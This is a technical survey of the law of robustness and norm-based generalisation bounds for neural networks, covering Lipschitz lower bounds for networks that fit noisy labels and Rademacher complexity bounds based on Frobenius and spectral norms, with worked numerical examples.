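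The proof first considers a single function chosen before anyone sees the data. To fit coin-toss labels, it has to be near +1 on about half the inputs and near −1 on the other half. At least one of these values is 1 or more away from the function's mean, and isoperimetry makes such outputs very rare. Leaving constants aside, the probability of fitting all n labels is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{nd}{L^2}\right)$$

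A model can still fit the labels if it can represent enough functions. With N functions, the probability that at least one fits is at most N times the probability for a single function, so log N has to be at least about nd/L². For 10,000 examples in 3,000 dimensions and L = 5, nd/L² is 1.2 million. A model with p bounded parameters can represent infinitely many functions, but only about $e^p$ that differ noticeably, again ignoring logarithms, so it needs about 1.2 million parameters.

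When the labels are a target plus noise, Bubeck and Sellke first show that if a function's error is ε below the noise floor, the average product of its output and the label noise is almost certainly at least ε/4. The function must therefore have fit some of the noise, and the counting argument applies to that part. The law does not apply to a network that stops training at the noise floor.

The size of the weights hardly matters in this theorem. Larger weights allow more distinguishable functions, but they enter the bound only through a logarithm. For deep networks, Bubeck and Sellke get a lower bound of order

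$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p \log \bar{B}}}$$

where $\bar{B}$ limits the product of the layers' spectral norms, with any norm below 1 counted as 1. Lowering this limit from a million to ten raises the guaranteed Lipschitz constant by a factor of only about 2.4. Making a large network sparse does not avoid the law either. If only s of its p weights are nonzero, s takes the place of p, apart from a factor of about log p.

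The trade-off is close to the best possible. One can specify a sum of bumps, much like the tents, with n(d + 1) numbers, or about 30 million in the example. Projecting the inputs onto 300 dimensions first reduces this to 3 million, but it also shrinks all distances by a factor of about 3.2, so the Lipschitz constant grows by the same factor.

Isoperimetry also applies to the target, since the target does not depend on the training sample, and this weakens Lip(f) as a guard. On the sphere in 3,000 dimensions, a target whose values typically vary by about 1 needs a Lipschitz constant of order 55. A linear target of this kind has a weight vector of length 55. Fitting the coin-toss labels required a Lipschitz constant of only 1.5, so any limit on Lip(f) that allows this target is too loose to prevent fitting the noise.

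The situation is less extreme if the inputs fall into well-separated clusters, because a target with a small Lipschitz constant can then take different values on different clusters. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem still applies if each cluster satisfies isoperimetry and there are far fewer clusters than examples.

### Why the weights cannot be unlimited in general

A single number with unlimited digits can store a whole dataset, so a law based on the number of parameters needs some limit on the parameters' size. Bubeck and Sellke showed that this problem also arises in networks with three weight matrices. They divided the sphere into $2^d$ cells by the signs of the coordinates. If n is at most $2^d/100$, at least three quarters of the n inputs almost always fall in a cell with no other input. They listed every way of assigning +1 or −1 to the cells and extended each assignment to a function on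 the whole sphere. One parameter selects a function from this list, and at least one function in the list fits at least three quarters of the labels.

The Lipschitz constant of these functions is at most of order $d^{3/2}$. For d = 50 and n at its maximum of about 11 trillion, the Lipschitz constant is about 35,000. With one parameter, the law would require a Lipschitz constant of about 24 million, ignoring constant factors and logarithms.

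The example is artificial because the selecting parameter can be as large as $2^{2^d}$ and the network uses a specially constructed activation function that Bubeck and Sellke cannot write down explicitly. They left open whether ReLU networks with unlimited weights can violate the law in the same way.

### Two-layer ReLU networks with any weights

The original conjecture placed no limit on the weights. In July 2026, in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, Yitzchak Shmalo proved it for ReLU networks up to a logarithm. If a two-layer network fits coin-toss labels exactly, or with a mean squared error of at most 1/2, then with high probability

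$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \ge c \sqrt{\frac{n}{k \log(C k n d)}}$$

where c and C are fixed numbers. The result covers inputs spread evenly over a sphere in at least three dimensions, and normally distributed inputs if d is large enough compared with log n.

Unlimited weights are a problem for the counting argument because they seem to allow unlimited numbers of functions. Shmalo avoids this by counting the functions themselves. The first step is to rewrite the network as

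$$f(x) = v \cdot x + c_0 + \sum_j \alpha_j \, \mathrm{ReLU}(u_j \cdot x - t_j)$$

where every $u_j$ has length 1 and each term bends the function along a different hyperplane. Units that bend it along the same hyperplane are merged, so large weights that cancel there disappear.

The rigidity lemma then limits the remaining coefficients. For inputs in a ball, it states that

$$|\alpha_j| \le 2 \, \mathrm{Lip}(f)$$

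As in Jentzen and Kröger's proof, the slope can change by at most 2 Lip(f) at a bend. Two different hyperplanes meet, if at all, in a set of lower dimension, so each hyperplane contains points that lie on no other. Only one term bends when a path crosses the hyperplane at such a point, so the slope changes by $\alpha_j$.

The lemma also applies to units that nearly cancel. The function 10,000 · ReLU(x) − 10,000 · ReLU(x − 0.001) never exceeds 10, but its slope between the two bends is 10,000. A function with a small Lipschitz constant can therefore be described with moderate coefficients, no matter how large the original network's weights are. This makes the number of noticeably different functions finite, so Bubeck and Sellke's argument holds.

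On a sphere, the lemma limits $|\alpha_j|\sqrt{1 - t_j^2}$ instead, which allows larger coefficients for units that are active only on a small cap. The lemma fails on a circle because a line meets a circle in at most two points, and four units can share these points so that every change of slope cancels. The coefficients can then be arbitrarily large while the Lipschitz constant stays small.

A version of the theorem replaces the width with one plus the number of different hyperplanes along which the function bends. Adding redundant units therefore does not loosen the bound. As of July 2026, it was not known whether the logarithm is necessary.

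Shmalo also gives a gentle network that fits noise, with explicit conditions. If no two inputs on the sphere have an inner product above 1/8 in absolute value, a two-layer ReLU network of width 2n can fit any labels between −1 and 1 with a Lipschitz constant below 5. It uses a pair of units for each example:

$$4 y_i \left[ \mathrm{ReLU}\left(x_i \cdot x - \tfrac{3}{4}\right) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i \cdot x - 1) \right]$$

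The first unit is active only on a cap around $x_i$, where the function rises from 0 to the label. The condition on the inner products keeps the caps apart, so at most one pair changes the output at any point. The second unit is never active on the sphere, so n units would be enough there. The 10,000 random inputs in 3,000 dimensions almost certainly meet the condition. A network with 20,000 units can therefore fit all their coin-toss labels with a Lipschitz constant of at most 5.

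Training may not find the gentlest fit. Shmalo trained ReLU networks of three widths on 192 random labels in 24 dimensions and penalised a path norm to push the Lipschitz constant down:

| Width k | Mean squared error (noise floor 1) | Steepest slope found | √(n/k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.152 | 5.52 | 2.83 |
| 96 | 0.136 | 4.88 | 1.41 |
| 384 | 0.128 | 4.75 | 0.71 |

The slope barely fell as the width grew sixteenfold. By the two-point argument, a slope of roughly 2.5 would have been enough to fit these labels exactly, so even the widest network was about twice as steep as necessary. Shmalo notes that the penalty only approximates the Lipschitz constant and that training did not reach the true minimum.

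### Data that are crowded or unevenly spread

Real inputs are not spread evenly over a sphere. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) drops the assumption of isoperimetry and allows any distribution of inputs in a ball of radius 1. A function with a small Lipschitz constant need not be nearly constant on such data. If the inputs form two clusters at opposite ends of the ball, its outputs can differ by almost 2 Lip(f) between them. Wu and colleagues used only the fact that outputs cannot differ by more than 2 Lip(f) to obtain a lower bound on Lip(f) of order √(n/p), which is smaller than Bubeck and Sellke's by a factor of √d.

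Bubeck and Sellke present their result as confirming the two-layer conjecture for weights of polynomial size, but they state the conjecture with p as the number of parameters, whereas Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj counted units. For 10,000 examples in 3,000 dimensions and 100 units, the original conjecture gives a bound of 10 times a constant, while √(n/p) with p counting parameters is only about 0.18. That is below the Lipschitz constant of 1 needed just to fit the labels 1 and −1 at two opposite points on the unit sphere.

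Their second theorem needs no assumption about the model at all. In three or more dimensions, fitting the labels to ε below the noise floor requires

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \ge c \, \epsilon \, n^{1/d}$$

once n is large enough. This extends the argument about neighbours from the interval to higher dimensions. If n points fill a d-dimensional ball evenly, neighbours are about $n^{-1/d}$ apart. For 10,000 points, $n^{1/d}$ is 22 in three dimensions, 2.5 in ten and 1.003 in 3,000. To raise it to 10 takes $10^d$ points. The constant in the theorem is also small. The guaranteed value stays below 1 until n exceeds $768^d$, so the theorem describes how the requirement grows and gives no usable figure for an actual dataset.

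Wu and colleagues call this growth a curse of big data, because a network that fits all its labels becomes less stable with more data. They suggest reducing the training set or spreading the inputs over more dimensions. The same theorem is useful for preventing a network from fitting noise, because a limit on the Lipschitz constant becomes more effective with more data, though less effective with more dimensions.

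Image datasets probably lie between these extremes. The 60,000 training images of MNIST vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. Bubeck and Sellke work with an effective dimension between 15 and 150. Even at 15, $n^{1/d}$ is only about 2, so the number of images alone does not force an interpolating function to be steep.

Bubeck and Sellke also used the effective dimension to estimate how large a network must be to classify MNIST robustly, meaning that small changes to an image don't change its classification. Their law suggests between 1 million and 10 million parameters. In the experiments they cite, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. They describe the comparison as highly speculative. It depends on guesses for the effective dimension and the noise level, and the experiments measured robustness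 on test images, not the Lipschitz constant.

### Classifiers and new inputs

These laws measure fit by squared error, which fixes the scale of the output. A classifier only has to get the sign right, so dividing its output by 100 lowers its Lipschitz constant by a factor of 100 without changing its decisions. A limit on Lip(f) therefore does little to restrict a classifier unless its outputs must also clear the decision boundary by a fixed margin.

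Shmalo extended the two-layer law to classifiers with r outputs. If the network's total squared error is ε below the total noise floor, at least one output's error must be at least ε/r below its own noise floor. The guaranteed minimum Lipschitz constant is therefore smaller by a factor of r, which is ten for MNIST, and the logarithm in the bound is slightly larger. The bound also uses the number of distinct hyperplanes along which any output bends instead of the number of units, so outputs that share hidden units also share this limit.

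Bubeck and Sellke restated their law as a guarantee about new data that holds for other measures of error. For a bounded loss that changes no faster than the output, the gap between the average loss on the training data and on new data is at most of order

$$L \sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}}$$

apart from logarithms and terms that shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 examples in 3,000 dimensions, 300,000 parameters and L = 1, this is 0.1. If L has to be 55 to accommodate the target, it is 5.5, which guarantees nothing for a loss between 0 and 1.

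A limit on the Lipschitz constant cannot by itself guarantee good predictions in high dimensions. Wu and colleagues studied learning methods that always return a function with a Lipschitz constant of at most L. For L = 1, they proved that every such method has some data distribution in $d$ dimensions on which its expected error stays at least 1/4 above the noise floor unless it is trained on at least $4^d/2$ examples. That is about 524,000 examples in ten dimensions, and each further dimension quadruples the number. This happens because the ball of inputs holds so many separated points that most never appear in the training set, and a function with a small Lipschitz constant can still take a different value at each. The theorem concerns the worst distribution, so a particular target may need far fewer examples.

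### What a limit on the weights adds

Husain and Balle (2021), in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*, put limits on the weights into a law of robustness. They considered two-layer networks without biases in which the vector of outgoing weights has length at most α and each unit's incoming weight vector has length at most β. Any such network that fits the coin-toss labels has, with high probability,

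$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \ge \frac{c}{\alpha\beta} \sqrt{\frac{n}{k}}$$

Husain and Balle move all the inputs towards the origin until no network in the class can tell the positive examples from the negative ones. If every input moves by at most s, the average output changes by at most s · Lip(f), so a network that separated the examples before the move must have a Lipschitz constant large enough to account for the difference. For a network of D weight matrices in which the absolute weights entering each unit sum to at most β, the same method gives a bound of order $\sqrt{n}/(2\beta)^D$.

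They conclude that keeping the Lipschitz constant fixed as n grows requires about as many units as examples. But a network in this class needs that many units to fit the labels at all. The class's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its best function matches random labels on average, is at most αβ√(k/n). An exact fit gives a value of 1, so αβ must be at least about √(n/k). Substituting this into the theorem leaves a lower bound of at most c, which is about 0.007 in their proof, while the two-point argument already gives at least 1. The need for so many units therefore comes from the limit on the weights and has little to do with the Lipschitz constant. The same reasoning applies to their bound for deeper networks.

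Bubeck and colleagues proved a bound that shows the effect of the weights directly. For a two-layer ReLU network with outgoing weights $a_j$, incoming weight vectors $w_j$ and no biases, fitting the coin-toss labels requires

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} |a_j| \, \|w_j\| \ge \sqrt{n}$$

The sum on the left is a version of the path norm. The right side does not depend on the width, because each unit can match random labels only slightly. If a unit's incoming weight vector has length 1, multiplying each of its outputs by the sign of the corresponding label and adding the results gives a total of order √n, even for the best direction. An exact fit needs a total of n, so the sum on the left must be at least of order √n, however many units there are. Counting each bias as another incoming weight changes the result only by a constant factor.

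A wider network can therefore fit noise with a smaller Lipschitz constant, but not with a smaller weight norm. Bubeck and Sellke cite earlier work showing that, for a norm of this kind, a network that fits the data can have nearly the smallest possible size and nearly the smallest possible norm at the same time.

The two requirements also grow at very different rates as random inputs are added to the sphere in 3,000 dimensions:

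| Examples with coin-toss labels | Lowest Lip(f) that fits them | Lower bound on the sum of \|a\| ‖w‖ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.51 | 1,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 1.53 | 10,000 |

Suppose each label is the value of a linear target plus random noise of +1 or -1, and the target's values typically vary by about 1. The target has a Lipschitz constant of 55, and two ReLU units can compute it with a weight sum of 110. With a million examples, by the extension theorem, some function fits all the noisy labels with a Lipschitz constant below 10. Any limit on Lip(f) that allows the target therefore also allows this function.

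A two-layer network needs a weight sum of at least 1,000 to fit the noise alone, and about 110 to represent the target. Subtracting the target from a network that fits the noisy labels leaves one that fits the noise, so fitting the noisy labels takes a sum of at least about 890. Any limit between 110 and 890 therefore allows the target but rules out interpolation. The corresponding parameter norms are about 15 for the target and at least 42 for interpolation. With only 10,000 examples the gap disappears, because fitting the noise alone might take a sum of no more than 100.

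## Generalisation theorems: which norms limit the fitting of random labels

Rademacher complexity lets us show that networks of any depth need large weights to fit coin-toss labels. It also links how well networks can fit noise to their error on new inputs.

### Measuring the fit to random labels

To find the Rademacher complexity of a class of networks, toss a coin to label each of the n training inputs +1 or −1. Then pick the network whose outputs agree best with these labels, and average its score over all possible labellings:

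$$\mathcal{R} = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon} \, \sup_{f} \, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i f(x_i)$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ is the random label of $x_i$. If a network fits its labels exactly, every product $\varepsilon_i f(x_i)$ is 1, and so is their average. A class that can fit every labelling therefore has complexity at least 1, so a class with complexity below 1 cannot fit them all. Smaller complexities give larger lower bounds on the error. For example, if the complexity is 0.5, the mean squared error on coin-toss labels is on average at least (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25, compared with a noise floor of 1.

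A complexity above 1 does not by itself show that a class can fit random labels, because large outputs also raise the complexity. Suppose the class contains the functions f(x) = wx with |w| up to 1,000, and all 10,000 inputs equal 1. The complexity is then about 8, even though each function gives the same output for every input.

The link to new inputs comes from comparing the training set with a second sample of the same size. Swapping the i-th examples of the two samples changes nothing on average, because both come from the same source. One can therefore decide each swap by a coin toss, and the largest difference in average loss between the samples becomes a score against random signs. Each sample contributes one Rademacher complexity. For a loss between 0 and 1 that changes no faster than the output, the standard theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the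 class satisfies

$$\text{expected loss on new data} \le \text{training loss} + 2\mathcal{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Strictly, this $\mathcal{R}$ is also an average over training sets, but the norm bounds below hold for any inputs of length at most B.

Linear functions show how a norm limits the complexity. If the weight vector has length at most M, the highest total score is M times the length of $\sum_i \varepsilon_i x_i$, reached when the weight vector points in the direction of that sum. The expected squared length of the sum equals the sum of the squared input lengths, because the cross terms have random signs and average to zero. For n inputs of length at most B, the complexity is therefore at most MB/√n, which does not depend on the input dimension d.

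### Peeling off the layers

In 2015 Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro extended this bound to deep ReLU networks. If the D weight matrices have Frobenius norms with product M, the complexity is at most of order

$$\frac{2^D M B}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The width k does not appear in the bound, but for ten layers the first factor is 1,024. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir restate and improve the bound in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*.

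Both proofs remove one layer at a time. In a network with one output, the last matrix is a single row of weights, so the linear argument replaces that row with its length. This leaves the length of a vector with one coordinate for each unit in the last hidden layer. Each coordinate is the sum of that unit's outputs on the examples, each multiplied by the example's random label.

Doubling a unit's incoming weights doubles its coordinate. The squared lengths of the units' incoming weight vectors sum to the squared Frobenius norm, so fixing that norm fixes their total. The vector of coordinates is longest when one unit has the whole total and the others have zero incoming weights, which removes the width from the bound.

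The proof then drops the remaining unit's ReLU, since applying a ReLU does not help a class of functions match random labels. But the length of a vector is never negative, so a unit that matches the opposite of every label counts as much as one that matches the labels. Allowing for both cases doubles the bound, and repeating these steps for every layer gives a factor of $2^D$.

Golowich and colleagues keep the steps but apply them to the exponential of the score. For any positive number λ, Jensen's inequality gives

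$$n\mathcal{R} \le \frac{1}{\lambda} \log \, \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon} \, \sup_f \, \exp\left(\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i f(x_i)\right)$$

Each layer still costs a factor of 2, but these factors now multiply inside the logarithm, where $2^D$ becomes D log 2. After the last step only M times the length of the sum of all $\varepsilon_i x_i$ is left. Its average is at most MB√n, and it rarely strays far from the average, because flipping one label changes it by at most 2MB. Together these facts give

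$$n\mathcal{R} \le \frac{D \log 2}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda M^2 B^2 n}{2} + MB\sqrt{n}$$

A larger λ reduces the first term and increases the second. At the best λ the bound becomes

$$\mathcal{R} \le \frac{MB\left(\sqrt{2D \log 2} + 1\right)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For ten layers, the factor in brackets is 4.7.

The same method improves Bartlett's early bounds for networks in which the absolute weights entering each unit sum to at most A. For five layers, the new bound grows as A⁵, compared with A¹⁵ for Bartlett's 1996 bound.

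### The bound in numbers

For a two-layer network and 10,000 inputs of length at most 1, the bound on the complexity is M/37.5, where M is the product of the Frobenius norms. If M is below about 37, such networks cannot fit every labelling, whatever their width. If M is at most 10, the complexity is at most 0.27, and the chance that some network in the class fits a random labelling is less than one in 100 billion, because changing a single label has so little effect on the best score in the class.

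The figure of 37 has the right order of magnitude. If the 10,000 inputs are perpendicular vectors of length 1, the sum of all $\varepsilon_i x_i$ is a weight vector that fits every label. Its length is 100, and two ReLU units can compute the resulting linear function with a Frobenius product of 200. The previous section's direct argument for two-layer networks raises the lower limit from 37 to 100 but does not extend to deeper networks.

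The theorem leaves out biases. Treating the hidden units' biases in a two-layer network as extra incoming weights raises the bound on the input norm to √2 and lowers the threshold to about 26. Weight decay penalises the squared parameter norm, and the product of the two Frobenius norms is at most half of this, so a two-layer network without biases stays below the original threshold if its parameter norm is below 8.6.

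The theorem requires a class of networks chosen before seeing the data, but weight decay doesn't set a limit on the weight norm in advance. A standard technique is to apply the theorem to the limits 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, then use the smallest limit that the trained network meets. Golowich and colleagues note that this turns the bound into a guarantee for any trained network.

Ruling out a perfect fit to noise is also easier than guaranteeing good predictions. With 10,000 examples, the norm product must be below 2 to bring the term $2\mathcal{R}$ down to 0.1.

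Depth makes the limit much harder to meet. If ten layers each have a Frobenius norm of 2, their norm product is 1,024, and the complexity bound is 48 with 10,000 examples. Bringing the bound below 1 would take more than 23 million examples or, with the original 10,000, a norm product below 21, which is about 1.36 per layer.

Even a deep network that only copies one of its inputs, and so cannot fit noise, can exceed this limit. A layer that passes on two numbers unchanged has Frobenius norm √2 ≈ 1.41. If a network carries two positive inputs through nine such hidden layers and then outputs one of them, the product of its Frobenius norms is about 22.6, which is too large for the theorem, although all its spectral norms are 1.

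### Corrections for depth

In 2017 Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky started from the spectral norms instead and added a correction. As Golowich and colleagues restate it, their bound is of order

$$\frac{B}{\sqrt{n}} \left(\prod_{i=1}^{D} \|W_i\|_2\right) \left(\sum_{i=1}^{D} \left(\frac{\rho_i}{\|W_i\|_2}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}$$

apart from logarithms, where $\rho_i$ is the sum of the lengths of the rows of $W_i$. Each ratio in the correction is at least 1, so the correction is at least $D^{3/2}$, or 32 for ten layers.

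The correction factor in the spectral bound is usually large in wide networks. A random 1,000 by 1,000 matrix whose entries have variance 2/1,000 has rows of length about 1.4 and a spectral norm of about 2.8, so the sum of its row lengths is about 500 times its spectral norm. A network with two such matrices and a single output, whose outgoing weights have the same variance, has a spectral product of about 11 and a correction factor of about 1,400. The numerator of the spectral bound is therefore about 16,000. The numerator of the Frobenius bound for the same network is only about 8,600, even though its product of norms is far larger.

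The Frobenius bound does not need the factor √D for every network. If every layer has a single unit, even a very deep network computes only a multiple of one ReLU. Golowich and colleagues extend this observation to wider networks. If the product of the Frobenius norms is at most ten times the product of the spectral norms, then one of the first 100 layers must have a ratio of Frobenius norm to spectral norm of at most $10^{1/100} \approx 1.02$, because this ratio is at least 1 in every layer.

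A matrix with this ratio stretches its second direction at most 22% as much as its first, so it passes on little more than a single number, and the later layers can only compute a function of that number. The resulting bound does not depend on depth or width if both norm products stay within fixed limits, but it shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$.

Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, kept the faster rate. The refinement uses the ratio $R_m$ of the spectral product to the Frobenius product over the first m layers, with $R_0 = 1$:

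$$\mathcal{R} \le \frac{15 M B}{\sqrt{n}} \sqrt{R_0 + R_1 + \cdots + R_{D-1}}$$

If every layer's spectral norm is at most half its Frobenius norm, the sum stays below 2 at any depth, and the factor multiplying MB/√n is at most 21. The factor in the bound of Golowich and colleagues reaches 21 only at about 290 layers, so Sellke's result improves how the bound grows with depth more than it improves the bound's value for ordinary networks. All these Frobenius bounds still contain the product M, which is 1,024 for ten layers of norm 2.

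### Why a limit on the spectral norms is not enough

A limit on the spectral norms alone would be easier to meet in deep networks, and it would limit the Lipschitz constant directly. Golowich and colleagues proved that it cannot control the Rademacher complexity independently of the width. If S is the product of the limits on the spectral norms, the complexity can be at least of order

$$\frac{S B \sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

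The example spreads the inputs over k coordinate axes, with n/k inputs on each. The first layer multiplies each coordinate by its own weight, and the network outputs a multiple of the largest result. Each weight takes the sign of the majority of the random labels on its axis. A spectral limit lets all k weights have the maximum size at once. A Frobenius limit bounds the sum of their squares, so k weights of equal magnitude can each be only 1/√k of that size.

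This example does not answer the question for ReLU networks, because it takes a maximum over all the units, which a layer of ReLUs does not do, and because a class with high complexity cannot necessarily fit arbitrary labels. *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2022) gives a construction that avoids both problems.

Suppose a network has k hidden units without biases, and its n inputs have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Each input has its own list of k signs, one for each hidden unit, with half positive and half negative in random order. For each input labelled +1, we multiply the input by a small number δ and by each unit's sign from the list, then add the result to that unit's incoming weights. We add nothing for inputs labelled −1.

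Because the inputs are perpendicular, each input labelled +1 can produce a pre-activation of δ in half of the k hidden units and −δ in the other half. The ReLU zeroes the negative half, so if every outgoing weight is 1/√k, the output is δ√k/2. Inputs labelled −1 give an output of 0. Setting δ = 4/√k makes the two outputs 2 and 0, and an output bias of −1 shifts them to the labels +1 and −1.

The random signs largely cancel in the spectral norm of the first matrix, but the Frobenius norm adds up squares and allows no cancellation. For 10,000 inputs, half of them labelled +1, the norms are approximately:

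| Width k | Product of spectral norms | Product of Frobenius norms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32 | 283 |
| 10,000 | 6.8 | 283 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.3 | 283 |

A limit of 7 on the spectral product keeps the Lipschitz constant at 7 or below, but it still allows a network of width 10,000 to fit all 10,000 labels. A limit of 37 on the Frobenius product prevents a network of any width from fitting them all.

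Vardi and colleagues show that two-layer networks with a spectral product of at most S can fit any labels on roughly S²k inputs, up to a constant factor, if the input dimension is large enough and the number of inputs exceeds the width. With a Frobenius product of at most M, the number of inputs on which networks of any width can fit any labels is at most of order M², up to logarithmic factors. This second result holds for every activation function that has a bounded slope and is 0 at 0, whereas the peeling proof relied on special properties of the ReLU.

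The construction needs at least as many dimensions as examples. In fewer dimensions, a Frobenius limit may be an even stronger guard. Vardi and colleagues prove that a wide enough network can fit any labels on about M√d inputs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For M = 1,000 and d = 100, that is about 10,000 inputs, while the upper bound of order M² is about a million. They leave open where in this range the true capacity lies.

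A smooth activation function removes the problem with spectral limits. In the construction, the effects of δ and −δ fail to cancel only because the ReLU has a corner at zero. A smooth function is nearly straight over such a short interval, so the two effects almost cancel. If the activation function is a power series with coefficients $a_1, a_2, \ldots$, Vardi and colleagues prove that the complexity is at most

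$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{j \ge 1} |a_j| \, (B\|W_1\|_2)^j$$

where α is the length of the outgoing weight vector. The width does not appear, and neither does any Frobenius norm of the first matrix.

This exception is of little use for networks whose activation functions are close to ReLUs. One of the paper's examples is a smoothed ReLU that approaches the ReLU as its sharpness r grows. For $B\|W_1\|_2 = 1$, the paper's estimate of the sum is about 2 at r = 1, 62 at r = 2 and 14,000 at r = 3. At r = 3 and α = 1, it would take almost 200 million training examples to bring the bound below 1.

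Spectral limits also restrict the fitting of random labels in certain convolutional networks, where all the units apply the same small set of weights to different patches of the input. This sharing prevents the units' signs from varying independently, as they can in an MLP.

### The detour through the Lipschitz constant

For two-layer networks without biases, one can calculate what it costs to argue through the Lipschitz constant instead of directly from the weights. Let M again be the product of the two Frobenius norms. By Husain and Balle's law, a network that fits coin-toss labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least (c/M)√(n/k). But the Lipschitz constant is also at most M. Combining the two gives

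$$M \ge \sqrt{c} \left(\frac{n}{k}\right)^{1/4}$$

At a fixed width, this lower bound on M grows as $n^{1/4}$, but it shrinks as the network widens. The Rademacher bound requires M to grow as $n^{1/2}$ at any width. With 10,000 examples and 100 units, the first bound rules out only products below about 0.26, using the constant of 0.007 from Husain and Balle's proof, while the Rademacher bound rules out products below 37.

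Shmalo's lower bound of roughly √(n/k) on the Lipschitz constant also applies to M. The bound grows as $n^{1/2}$ at a fixed width, but it becomes uninformative once the network has about as many units as examples.

### Counting all the functions with a limited slope

The generalisation theorem of Petersen and Zech covers every network whose Lipschitz constant on the cube of inputs between −1 and 1 is at most L and whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. It requires no bound on any weight norm. The proof uses a covering number, the number of functions needed to approximate every function in the class to within a given accuracy η.

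To see how large this number is, divide the cube into cells with sides of about η/L. Within a cell a function changes by only about η, ignoring factors that depend on the dimension. To describe it to this accuracy, it is enough to record whether its value goes up a step, goes down a step or stays the same from one cell to the next. There are about $(L/\eta)^d$ cells, so the logarithm of the covering number is at most a constant times $(L/\eta)^d$. The gap between training loss and expected loss is then at most of order

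$$\sqrt{\frac{(L/\eta)^d}{n}} + \eta$$

plus a term that shrinks as 1/√n. A finer grid reduces the second term but increases the first. Petersen and Zech choose $\eta = n^{-1/(d+2)}$, which makes both terms shrink at this rate. The constant in front contains $L^{d/2}$, so for L = 2 and ten dimensions it includes a factor of 32.

Even without the constant, the rate becomes useless in high dimensions:

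| Input dimension d | $n^{-1/(d+2)}$ for n = 10,000 | Increase in data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.046 | 8 times |
| 10 | 0.46 | 4,096 times |
| 784 (MNIST images) | 0.99 | about $10^{237}$ times |

Golowich and colleagues obtain a slightly better rate of $n^{-1/d}$ from similar estimates, which makes no practical difference at 784 dimensions. Functions with a small Lipschitz constant can fit random labels on widely spaced inputs, so the slow rate is not just a weakness of the proofs.

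Petersen and Zech use the theorem to explain double descent, in which the error on new data falls as a network grows, rises near the size at which the network can just fit every label, and then falls again. They take the smaller of the Lipschitz bound and a bound based on the number of parameters. The resulting bound on the gap between training loss and loss on new data grows with the number of parameters for small networks and stays constant for large ones, while the training loss may keep falling. This explains the shape of the curve if the Lipschitz constant stays bounded as the network grows. In high dimensions it does not explain the size of the error, because the constant bound is too large.

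A Frobenius limit on the first layer alone can remove the dependence on the input dimension. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (Magen and Shamir, 2023) proves this for deep networks whose other layers have only spectral limits. A matrix with Frobenius norm F can stretch at most F²/η² perpendicular directions by a factor of more than η. To that accuracy, the later layers receive at most F²/η² numbers, however many coordinates the input has. The proof then counts Lipschitz functions of those numbers.

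If L is the product of the spectral norms of the later layers and inputs have length at most 1, a complexity of η requires at most

$$n = \left(\frac{LF}{\eta}\right)^{cL^2F^2/\eta^2}$$

examples for some constant c. The depth, the width and the input dimension do not appear. The price is an enormous sample. With L = 1, F = 2 and η = 0.5, the formula gives about 4 billion examples even if c is 1. Magen and Shamir show that this exponential growth is unavoidable if the later layers may be any function with a bounded Lipschitz constant.

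### Distance from initialisation

Training starts from random weights, which already have large Frobenius norms in a wide network, and often changes them by much less than that. It is therefore natural to limit the distance from the initial weights instead of the size of the weights. For linear functions, centring the limit on the initial weights does not make the class any better at fitting random labels. The initial weight vector adds the same fixed function to every member of the class, and a fixed function has zero average correlation with random labels.

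In a network with hidden layers, the initial weights can increase how much a weight change of a given size can fit. For any n, Magen and Shamir constructed a class of networks that can give n inputs of length at most 1 any combination of two output values that differ by 0.5. The first matrix may move by a Frobenius distance of only 1 from a fixed starting point $W_0$, whose spectral norm is only about 0.71, and a fixed function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 computes the output.

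In the construction, $W_0$ turns each input into a code for its position in the training set. The change in the weights adds a code for the whole list of labels, and the fixed function looks up the right entry. If $W_0$ were zero, the number of inputs would have a finite limit independent of the network's size. The fixed function is not a layer of ReLUs, so ordinary MLPs may not behave this way, but a proof that they don't would have to use more than the Lipschitz constant of the later layers.

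For a similar class of linear predictors, training can succeed even though a capacity bound fails. These predictors have several outputs, and their weight matrix stays within Frobenius distance F of $W_0$. Magen and Shamir prove that, with a suitable convex loss, the class can fit arbitrarily many points in every possible way. Stochastic gradient descent on n examples still returns a predictor whose expected loss is at most FL/√n above the best in the class, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. For F = L = 1 and 10,000 examples, this gap is at most 0.01.

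For two-layer networks with a smooth activation function, Magen and Shamir also prove a bound that depends on the distance from initialisation and the spectral norm of $W_0$, but not on the width or the input dimension. This theorem does not cover the ReLU because it is not differentiable at zero.

Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, proved a bound that does cover the ReLU. They measure the change in a two-layer network by a path norm:

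$$\kappa = \sum_{j=1}^{k} |a_j| \, \|w_j - w_j^{(0)}\|$$

where $a_j$ is the outgoing weight of unit j, $w_j$ is its incoming weight vector after training, and $w_j^{(0)}$ is that vector at the start. The main term of the bound is κB/√n times a factor that grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the width. A second term depends on the outputs of the hidden units at the start. It remains even if training never moves the incoming weights, because the outgoing weights can still combine the units' outputs to match random labels.

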